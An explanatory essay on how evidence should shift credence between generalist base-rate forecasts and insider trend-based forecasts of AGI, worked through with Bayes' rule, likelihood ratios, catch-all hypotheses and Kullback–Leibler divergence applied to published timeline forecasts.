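# Generalist and insider AGI timelines: which side can evidence refute, and by how much

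## Generalist and insider forecasts of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord compares these two forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

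Generalist and insider forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), finds that much disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same. The forecasts also differ because they use different methods. Generalists start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and adjust for the case at hand. Insiders, who work in or close to AI laboratories, extrapolate measured trends in AI.

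### A base rate and a trend

Tom Davidson made a generalist forecast in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who heard each year only how much effort had gone into the field and that nobody had yet built AGI. The simplest way to work out that person's forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After 64 failed years, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

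Davidson rejects that figure because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the first year. He instead bases the starting chance on reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. One of his classes is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. If the first-year chance is 1/X, then after n failed years his preferred version of the rule gives a probability of m / (X − 1 + n + m) for success within the next m years. With X = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, that is 16/379, or about 4%. Counting researchers and computing power as well as years raises the estimate. His weighted average, which uses no benchmark results, came to 8%, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%.

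The insider example is a trend in the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, doubling about every 207 days over the whole period.

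At that pace, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year, so a model released a year after o3 should manage tasks of roughly six hours. A working month of 167 hours is six and a half doublings beyond o3's horizon, and the trend would reach it at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues give a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

An AI that can complete a month-long software task is still some way from AGI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, the evaluation group that developed the measure, warns that its tasks are self-contained and much cleaner than most paid work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the same trend to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation that depends on the trend continuing. An insider forecast of AGI therefore also needs a claim about which point on the trend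 matters. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, originally used time horizons to forecast its "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

### Methods and professions

"Generalist" and "insider" describe ways of forecasting and don't correspond well to professions. Many AI researchers forecast late dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey in which researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Staff at a laboratory also don't all share its official forecast. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, names only Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark as expecting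 AGI that soon, though it adds that many others at Anthropic probably expect it only somewhat later.

Superforecasters, the usual example of generalists, are people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median AGI date was slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The experts included academic scientists, economists and policy researchers as well as people from industry, so their forecasts are a poor proxy for those of laboratory staff.

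Some people have worked on both sides. Eli Lifland, a leader of the forecasting team Samotsvety, contributed to the forecasts in *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Samotsvety's members differ from other superforecasters in their interest in AI. Davidson followed his base-rate report with a 2023 model of how AI could speed up AI research. A forecast date therefore does not reveal the method behind it. Asking a forecaster what observation would change the date is more informative. A forecaster who answers "another decade without AGI" is reasoning as a generalist, while one who answers "two flat years in the time-horizon data" is reasoning as an insider.

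### The argument and three ways to read it

One argument about the two methods runs as follows:

1. Insider forecasts are sharp. They put most of their probability on a narrow range of results and say closely what next year should bring.
2. Generalist forecasts are diffuse. They spread their probability widely.
3. A sharp prediction has more ways to fail than a diffuse one.
4. Evidence can therefore hurt the insiders' case more than it can help it.

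The first premise holds better for next year's measurements than for the arrival of AGI, since an insider can predict the next benchmark result precisely and still be very uncertain about when AGI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is a leading voice for short timelines. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's 80% range for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

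Whether the argument is sound matters to anyone who has to choose a view before AGI arrives or fails to. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift until the events are upon us, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Until then, the only evidence is smaller results, such as benchmark scores, predicted dates that pass and years in which nothing decisive happens. The argument implies that disappointing results should move a reader a long way towards the generalists, and good results only a little way back. If the argument is wrong, a reader who updates like that will drift towards late dates almost whatever happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers in advance. For example, assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision when AI completes multiweek software projects on its own. Such a trigger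 makes sense only if evidence can count in the insiders' favour.

The conclusion is also ambiguous, and a reader could accept it in one sense while rejecting it in another.

The claim that insiders are easier to refute may mean that results refute them more often. Someone who expects next year's time horizon to fall between five and eight hours is wrong if it falls anywhere else, while someone who allows anything from two hours to two days will seldom be wrong. Insiders therefore do worse on a plain count of misses. But that count doesn't reflect how large a penalty each miss deserves, and it gives insiders no extra credit for being right with a narrow range.

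If the conclusion is read as a claim about strength, it means that a miss lowers the insiders' credibility more than a hit raises it. Whether this is true can be calculated from the probabilities that both sides gave the result beforehand. The number of ways a forecast can fail doesn't settle the question, because their combined probability under the forecast may still be low.

The complaint may instead be that people mark insiders down for misses that their forecasts allowed for. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the AI he describes will exist by then. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction, although it was meant as an illustrative scenario. A diffuse forecast gives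 critics no such year. If that is the whole complaint, the evidence itself is not biased against insiders, and the remedy is to score forecasts by their stated probabilities.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how far a result should move someone between two views. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how credible the reader finds one view relative to the other before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one view, divided by its probability under the other.

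Suppose a reader finds an insider forecast and a generalist forecast equally credible, so the prior odds are 1:1. The insider gave a 60% chance that some model would pass a certain test by the end of the year, and the generalist gave 20%. If a model passes, the likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3, and the posterior odds are 3:1 for the insider, or a 75% probability that the insider's forecast is the better one. If no model passes, the ratio is 40/80 and the odds are 1:2, which lowers that probability to one in three.

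Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that a forecaster can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Lifland and Erdil are far apart on AGI timelines, and a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. If both had given a particular score a 60% chance, reaching it would leave the odds between their views unchanged, so even an impressive score would not be evidence for the shorter timeline.

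Evidence can also count heavily against a generalist forecast. In a discussion of his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson describes a person who in 1956 gives 80% to Laplace's rule and 20% to the view that AGI is impossible. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year and over 90% in the first decade, so it gave only about a 2% chance to 64 years without AGI. By 2020, the person's probability that AGI is impossible has risen from 20% to 92%. If the person starts instead from a rule with a first-year chance of 1/100, the same 64 years without AGI had a probability of about 61%, and the probability that AGI is impossible reaches only 29%. Both rules extrapolate only from past failures, but Laplace's rule loses more credibility because it gave early success a much higher probability.

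### Falsifiability by degrees

The idea that bold predictions are especially open to refutation owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper. He held that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. For example, a single black swan would refute "All swans are white", but no number of white swans could prove it. Popper concluded that evidence can conclusively refute a theory but not conclusively confirm it. He also considered it a merit for a theory to rule out many possible observations, since a theory compatible with all of them gives us no information.

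A forecast that gives a result a 60% probability also gives its absence 40%, so neither outcome refutes it. This makes insiders' AGI forecasts different from the claim that all swans are white, which one black swan can refute but no number of white swans can prove. Popper recognized that, strictly speaking, no observation contradicts a statement of probability, and he thought scientists must decide to treat sufficiently improbable results as if the theory had forbidden them. Bayes' rule doesn't require that decision. Under the rule, a result shifts the odds between two forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, and refutes a forecast outright only if that forecast gave it zero probability.

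In its official forecast, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. To make this testable, Redwood Research interpreted "powerful AI" as AI that could automate virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work within a given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. The prediction fails if AI systems obviously cannot do any of these things by the start of July 2027.

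Anthropic did not specify a probability for its forecast. Redwood Research took it to be around 50% and put its own estimate at about 6%. On those numbers, Anthropic gave failure a 50% chance and Redwood 94%. If the two views started at even odds, a failure would move the odds to about 1:1.9 against Anthropic's view, leaving it roughly a 35% chance of being the better one. Redwood also warns against updating too hard on this one miss, though it wants the forecast's proponents to admit it and update if the forecast fails. Redwood's 6% estimate is now a year old and relied on a trend that pointed to three-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an Anthropic model had passed that mark by May.

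Amodei has also made a prediction whose failure would count far more against his view. In February 2025 he wrote that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, he gave a 5% chance that such AI would not exist by the end of 2030. If it doesn't, the odds would shift fourteenfold towards a rival who gave that outcome 70%. Both of his predictions concern much the same technology, and both can fail on a stated date. The first failure would roughly halve the odds on his view, and the second would come close to what Popper meant by refutation.

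## Writing each view as a probability distribution

Redwood Research had to supply a definition and a probability before anyone could score Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI", and it wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions too. Generalists can be even harder to score. Someone who expects AGI "much later than that" hasn't said how likely different benchmark results are next year, so no result can raise or lower that person's credibility.

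To calculate a likelihood ratio, both sides must give a probability for the same observation under the same conditions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments halted frontier training, AGI's late arrival would not count against those forecasts. A generalist who forecasts what will actually happen has to allow for such a halt, so one side must adjust its probability before the ratio can be calculated.

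### An insider distribution from coding speed

The AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizons alone, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to use the coding speedup, which is how many times faster software engineers at AGI companies work because of AI. Their simplest model assumes that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, grows exponentially. (A speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the gain is then zero.) The wait for the Automated Coder is

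months = doubling time × log₂(gain at Automated Coder ÷ gain now)

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speedup of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and a speedup of 20x at the Automated Coder. The gain, which is the speedup minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

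The evidence for these inputs is thin. METR's study of developers found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026, so Kokotajlo's 2x lies between the two. For the doubling time, Lifland and colleagues compare Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. But the later survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The surveys also aren't quite comparable, since the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly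 in deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both sense a slower pace.

Other plausible inputs move the date by years. These dates keep the 20x end point and start from mid-August 2026:

| Speedup in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
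| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

The end point matters less. Using the median of 32x from the project's full model would delay Kokotajlo's date by only three and a half months.

To turn these dates into a distribution, a forecaster has to weight the inputs. Suppose someone is sure of the 2x speedup and assigns a 25% probability to a doubling time of 3.5 months, 50% to 5 months and 25% to 8 months. The probability of an Automated Coder is then 25% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028. The remaining 25% falls in mid-2029, and a longer doubling time or a lower current speedup would make that date later.

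The full model does the same with many more inputs. It lets automation speed up later progress, and it combines the coding-speedup method with one based on time horizons and one based on the leading AI company's revenue. Each author then adjusts the result by judgement. These are their August forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
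| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is only modest evidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

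Halstead adjusted in the other direction. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead judged this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. The second cut nearly doubles the probability of having no Automated Coder by January 2035, from just over 10% to 20%. If there is none by then, Halstead's forecast will lose only about half as much credibility as the model's. Lifland also moved the model's dates later, to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

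The next surprise was that progress was faster than forecast. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The August distributions no longer describe these insiders' beliefs, but they were recorded in advance, so they can still be scored against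 later results.

### A generalist distribution from base rates

Davidson's base-rate method needs no measurements of AI at all. The rule that Davidson (2021) set out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* takes a simple form for a single year. With a first-year chance of 1/X and n failed years, next year's chance of success is

1 / (X + n)

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives the example of a first-year chance of 1/100 that falls to 1/200 after 100 failed years, because each failure adds one to the denominator. Forecasters must choose how fast the chance falls. One who was ten times as confident in the starting figure would lower it only to 1/110 after the same 100 failures. Davidson prefers the faster rule, which implies a 50% chance of success within the first X years when the first-year chance is 1/X.

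If X = 300 and n = 70 (the years from 1956 to the end of 2026), the chance of AGI next year is 1/370, or about 0.27%. The chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the next ten years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%. The cumulative chance reaches 10% in 2067 and 50% in 2395. Davidson favours starting chances between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give ten-year figures from 0.9% to 5.6%.

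Davidson's own central estimate, 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, is higher mainly because he also counts attempts by researchers' work and by the computing power used to train AI. With the same starting chance, counting years gives 4% by 2036, counting researchers' work gives 8%, and counting computing power gives 15%. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power were both growing fast, so each decade contained more attempts than the one before. He gives each count a weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. Lower and higher inputs that he also finds plausible give 5% and 35% by 2100.

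This framework gives probabilities only for whether AGI has been developed, not for a benchmark score, a coding speedup or a company's revenue. Kokotajlo's three medians imply a coding speedup of about 6.3x by August 2027, and Davidson's rule gives no figure to compare with that. Someone could add one by estimating how much coding would speed up if AGI were fifty years away, but the likelihood ratio would then depend entirely on that estimate. Davidson presents the result as a prior that other evidence can update. Epoch AI says one of the framework's main weaknesses is that it ignores how close AI already is to AGI.

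### Testing whether insiders are sharp and generalists diffuse

Real generalists do forecast measurements. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047 under the same condition.

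Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives rough unconditional probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 for the experts, and about 40% by 2047 for superforecasters. Davidson's central estimate is 20% by 2100. The two generalist forecasts are so far apart that evidence against one may support the other, so a reader has to choose which to test.

The insiders' forecasts also differ in sharpness. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder covers just over three years, while Lifland's covers 43 years. Ranges can widen as evidence comes in. When a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that data pointing to longer timelines might increase the uncertainty by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

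Whether a forecast is sharp also depends on the question. The illustration with X = 300 spreads AGI's arrival over centuries but assigns 97% to "no AGI by the end of 2036". On that question it is far sharper than Kokotajlo's forecast, and AGI in 2030 would be strong evidence against it. Superforecasters made a sharp forecast of this kind when they gave low odds to AI results in mathematics.

On near-term measurements, generalists sometimes extrapolate the insiders' own trend. The panel forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the superforecasters' median forecast was 3.5 hours. That growth implies a doubling about every 209 days, almost exactly the long-run rate of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for tasks at 50% success. The insiders had already moved to a faster rate.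 According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland had by April shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which would have raised the horizon to about 6.4 hours over the same period. Evidence could therefore separate the two groups here by showing which growth rate was right, but not whether base rates or trends are the better method.

The forecasting group FutureSearch adapted the insiders' models behind *AI 2027* and concluded in 2025 that progress would be slower, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at AI companies and government intervention. Its median date for a superhuman coder was 2032. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that an AGI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. This milestone is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat stronger.

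During 2025 the insiders drifted towards that date. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had reached late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. Nikola Jurkovic, who also contributed to the *AI 2027* forecasts, had an AGI median at the end of 2029. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's new median for the Automated Coder in mid-2028. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had also lowered the level of ability he thought the milestone required. FutureSearch itself moved only from 2032 to 2031.

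Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but a revised forecast shouldn't be scored on the evidence that prompted the revision. We should score the last version published before the result. That version also needs to include more than a median, as two possible results show if we treat the two coding milestones as the same. The first is that no AI reaches the milestone by April 2030. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave that outcome 10%, and FutureSearch's 2031 median implies more than 50%, so the ratio would favour FutureSearch by more than five to one. The second is that an AI reaches it by November 2027. Kokotajlo gave this 50%, but FutureSearch's median implies only that its probability was below 50%. The ratio would favour Kokotajlo by two to one if that probability was 25%, and by ten to one if it was 5%.

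### Whether evidence can justify a sharp forecast

Anyone who has moved from a diffuse forecast to a sharp forecast of early AGI must have made a large update. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50% in 2025. Davidson's central figure of 8% by 2036 corresponds to odds of 1 to 11.5. To get from there to 50% by 2029, someone needs evidence somewhat more than 11.5 times as probable if AGI comes early as if it doesn't. Two or three independent results with ratios between 2 and 4 would be enough. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debate whether AI's recent progress provides that much evidence.

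Benson-Tilsen reconstructs the case for early AGI as an induction: the range of tasks AI systems can do has kept growing, so although they may still do badly at truly novel ones, current research will soon fix this. Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies that inference. In Benson-Tilsen's view, a powerful mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and which humans mostly lack. If so, success at familiar tasks is weak evidence that AI has those ideas. Current systems also need far more data than people do, and a person with the same knowledge could do much that these systems cannot.

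Demski conceded part of this. He had argued that AI had advanced from primary-school to graduate level in about six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that AI learns mostly from human data, so a halt near human level would be no coincidence. Demski accepted that this defeats the argument as stated. He also agreed that the systems of the time did poorly on novel problems, citing their failed proofs of new theorems. AI's later results in mathematics have made that example out of date.

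Demski's other replies concern what happens when AI companies meet an obstacle:

- They have changed method before. Training on human ratings produced ChatGPT in 2022, and training on problems with checkable answers produced reasoning models in 2024. Each change raised the limit that the previous method had imposed.
- A failed attempt to improve AI costs little, so researchers can keep trying until something works. They don't need to foresee every obstacle.
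- AI doesn't need every human ability to speed up AI research. If it becomes good enough at the abilities that matter there, it can help to supply the rest.

The first two replies make it more likely that researchers will eventually overcome each obstacle, but they give little indication of when, so they do little to support a sharp forecast. The last reply can support one because it involves a measurable effect. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the size and growth of that speedup should differ depending on whether AGI is near or decades away.

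METR's November estimate is evidence of this kind, but outsiders can't examine most of what it is based on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside reader therefore observes that METR estimated a twofold acceleration after seeing confidential evidence, and has to ask how likely METR would have been to publish that estimate if AGI were still decades away.

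People who accept the estimate still disagree about what follows from it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, below the AI Futures Project's figure. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration shift the date a lot. He also thinks much of the new evidence shouldn't have been news, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. On that view, readers who had believed the companies should have changed their forecasts only a little in November.

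Ord, writing for Forethought, argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason for a broad distribution, because a narrow forecast assigns very little probability to well-informed people who disagree understanding the question better, although they do about half the time. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He suggests that averaging the distributions that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023 is a reasonable option.

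One reply is that the experts don't all have the same evidence. Staff at an AI company see results that outsiders don't, so disagreement between the two groups is a weaker reason to split the difference than disagreement between equally informed people would be. But insiders disagree among themselves too, and outsiders can't check what insiders have seen. The disagreement also changes over time. Ord cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as having a broad distribution, with a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

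Ord's advice is about planning, and averaging the forecasts works well for that. A reader who accepts his broad distribution can still learn which part of it to trust, but the forecasts have to stay separate for testing. If Kokotajlo's and Erdil's distributions start with equal weights of 50%, every new result shifts the weights according to the probability each distribution gave it, and the average narrows if one keeps doing better.

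### The catch-all problem

The alternative to an insider forecast is often just "something slower". Philosophers of science call a hypothesis like this a catch-all, because it covers every possibility that the named hypothesis leaves out. A catch-all gives a result no definite probability until someone lists its versions and weights them. The probability is then the weighted average:

P(result | something slower) = w₁ × P(result | version 1) + w₂ × P(result | version 2) + …

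Suppose that the result is a coding speedup of at least 4x in August 2027, and that an insider gives it 80%. Three versions of "something slower" might give it these invented probabilities:

| Version of "something slower" | Probability of a speedup of at least 4x |
|---|---|
| The gain doubles every 8 months | 40% |
| The speedup stalls | 10% |
| Coding speeds up on trend, but AGI needs something else | 80% |

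Even with the same insider forecast and the same result, the ratio depends on how a reader weights the three versions of the catch-all. With equal weights, the catch-all gives a 4x speedup a 43% probability, so that result favours the insider by a ratio of 80/43, or about 1.8. A reader who puts 70% on a stall, 20% on the 8-month doubling and 10% on AGI needing something else gets 23% and a ratio of 3.5. Someone who thinks, as Erdil does, that benchmarks reveal little about progress towards AGI might put 80% on the last version and 10% on each of the others, which gives 69% and a ratio of only 1.2.

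The result also changes the weights inside the catch-all. If they start equal, a 4x speedup raises the weight of "AGI needs something else" from 33% to 62%, because the speedup was most likely under that version. If a second test has the same probabilities, the catch-all now gives success a 62% chance, and the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Each further success favors the insiders less, because the weight within "something slower" shifts toward versions that also make success likely. The insiders would gain more from a result that is likely on their view but unlikely under those versions.

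Davidson handles a catch-all openly by putting starting weights on rival rules and on AGI being impossible. He sets the weights by intuition and invites readers to try their own. They are debatable, but because they are on record, nobody can change them unnoticed after a result comes in.

Insiders' distributions also include catch-alls. Halstead gives 40% to no Automated Coder by January 2030, and part of that covers unknown errors in the model, which imply nothing specific about next year's revenue or time horizons. The surprise of November raised the same problem on the fast side. Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This method assumes that the model was right and that the world had landed in one of its rare fast futures. But the model may have been wrong, in which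 case the rival hypothesis is "something faster", which has its own versions to list and weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the full model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

A reader who can't settle on weights can calculate the ratio under several sets of weights and report the range. In the coding example the range is 1.2 to 3.5, so a 4x speedup would favour the insider under all three sets, though only slightly under one.

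## When a miss costs a sharp forecast more than a hit earns

Once both sides have given probabilities for the same result, anyone can calculate whether a miss would count against the insiders more than a hit would count in their favour. It would if the two forecasts have the same centre and differ only in width, but often not if the generalists think the insiders' prediction is unlikely.

### Two forecasts with the same centre

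Suppose an insider and a generalist forecast the longest time horizon that any AI will have at the end of next year, and both consider six hours most likely. Horizons grow by doubling, so errors are easiest to measure in doublings. Three hours is one doubling below six, and 12 hours is one doubling above. Suppose also that both forecasts are normal distributions on this scale, with about 68% of their probability within one standard deviation of the centre. The insider's standard deviation is a quarter of a doubling, so the 68% range is 5.0 to 7.1 hours. The generalist's is a full doubling, so the range is 3 to 12 hours.

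If the result is z of the insider's standard deviations away from six hours, the likelihood ratio is

insider ÷ generalist = 4 × exp(−15z²/32)

The generalist spreads the same total probability over a range four times as wide, so at six hours the insider's curve is four times as high. Away from six hours, the insider's curve drops to exp(−z²/2) of its peak and the generalist's only to exp(−z²/32). Dividing one of these fractions by the other gives the exponential term.

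| Time horizon | Distance from 6 hours, in the insider's standard deviations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0 | 4:1 for the insider |
| 5.0 or 7.1 hours | 1 | 2.5:1 for the insider |
| 4.5 or 8.1 hours | 1.7 | 1:1 |
| 4.2 or 8.5 hours | 2 | 1.6:1 against the insider |
| 3.6 or 10.1 hours | 3 | 17:1 against the insider |
| 3 or 12 hours | 4 | 450:1 against the insider |

A result that exactly matches the insider's forecast shifts the odds 4:1 in the insider's favor, and no result can shift them further that way. A miss can shift them against the insider without limit. For example, a horizon of 3.6 hours shifts them 17:1, slightly more than two exact matches would offset (16:1).

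For forecasts like these, the argument is right about the size of the penalty, but large penalties are improbable if the insider's forecast is right. In that case, the result has a 91% chance of falling inside the break-even range, from 4.5 to 8.1 hours, and only a 0.3% chance of missing by three standard deviations or more. The size of the largest penalties also depends on how quickly the tails of a normal curve fall, which is one reason to limit the penalty for a miss.

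### The average weight of a result

When results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logs of the ratios add. The average log ratio therefore measures how fast evidence builds up. If each possible result has probability pᵢ under the true forecast and qᵢ under its rival, the average log ratio in favour of the true one is

Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two forecasts are identical and positive otherwise. Alan Turing used the same quantity in 1940 or 1941 to judge in advance how much a codebreaking procedure would reveal, as his wartime assistant Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray on Average* shows a related result, that the expected log of the probability a reader gives to the true view is never lower after the evidence than before.

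The divergence depends on which forecast is true. With natural logs, the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For the two time-horizon forecasts:

- If the insider's forecast is true, the average is ln 4 + 1/32 − 1/2, or about 0.9 nats per result in the insider's favour. That multiplies the odds by 2.5.
- If the generalist's forecast is true, the average is 16/2 − 1/2 − ln 4, or about 6.1 nats per result in the generalist's favour. That multiplies the odds by about 450.

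A correct insider would need almost seven results to build up as much evidence as a correct generalist gets, on average, from one. But a few very large misses by the insider raise that average a lot. The median result favours a correct generalist by only 7.6:1.

A single result can also mislead. If the generalist's forecast is true, the horizon has a 33% chance of landing between 4.5 and 8.1 hours, where it favours the insider. The chance that the combined evidence favours the insider falls to 17% with two independent results and 3% with five. If the insider's forecast is true, a single result has about a 9% chance of favouring the generalist. I. J. Good recalled the same problem with Turing's method, where the weight of evidence varied disconcertingly from one case to another.

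One on-trend year doesn't vindicate the insiders, because such a year would also occur often if a diffuse forecast with the same centre were correct.

### When the generalist expects a different result

Real forecasts often differ in their centres as well as their widths. For the end of 2026, the superforecasters' median time horizon was 3.5 hours, while the faster trend that Kokotajlo and Lifland had adopted implied about 6.4. If the generalist's centre is m of the generalist's own standard deviations away from the insider's, a perfect hit for the insider earns

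4 × exp(m²/2)

The next table keeps the insider's forecast at six hours and both widths as before, but moves the generalist's centre down.

| Generalist's centre | Result: 3.6 hours | Result: 6 hours | Result: 10.1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 17:1 against the insider | 4:1 for the insider | 17:1 against the insider |
| 3 hours | 22:1 against the insider | 6.6:1 for the insider | 4.9:1 against the insider |
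| 1.5 hours | 10:1 against the insider | 30:1 for the insider | 1.9:1 for the insider |
| 45 minutes | 1.8:1 against the insider | 360:1 for the insider | 50:1 for the insider |

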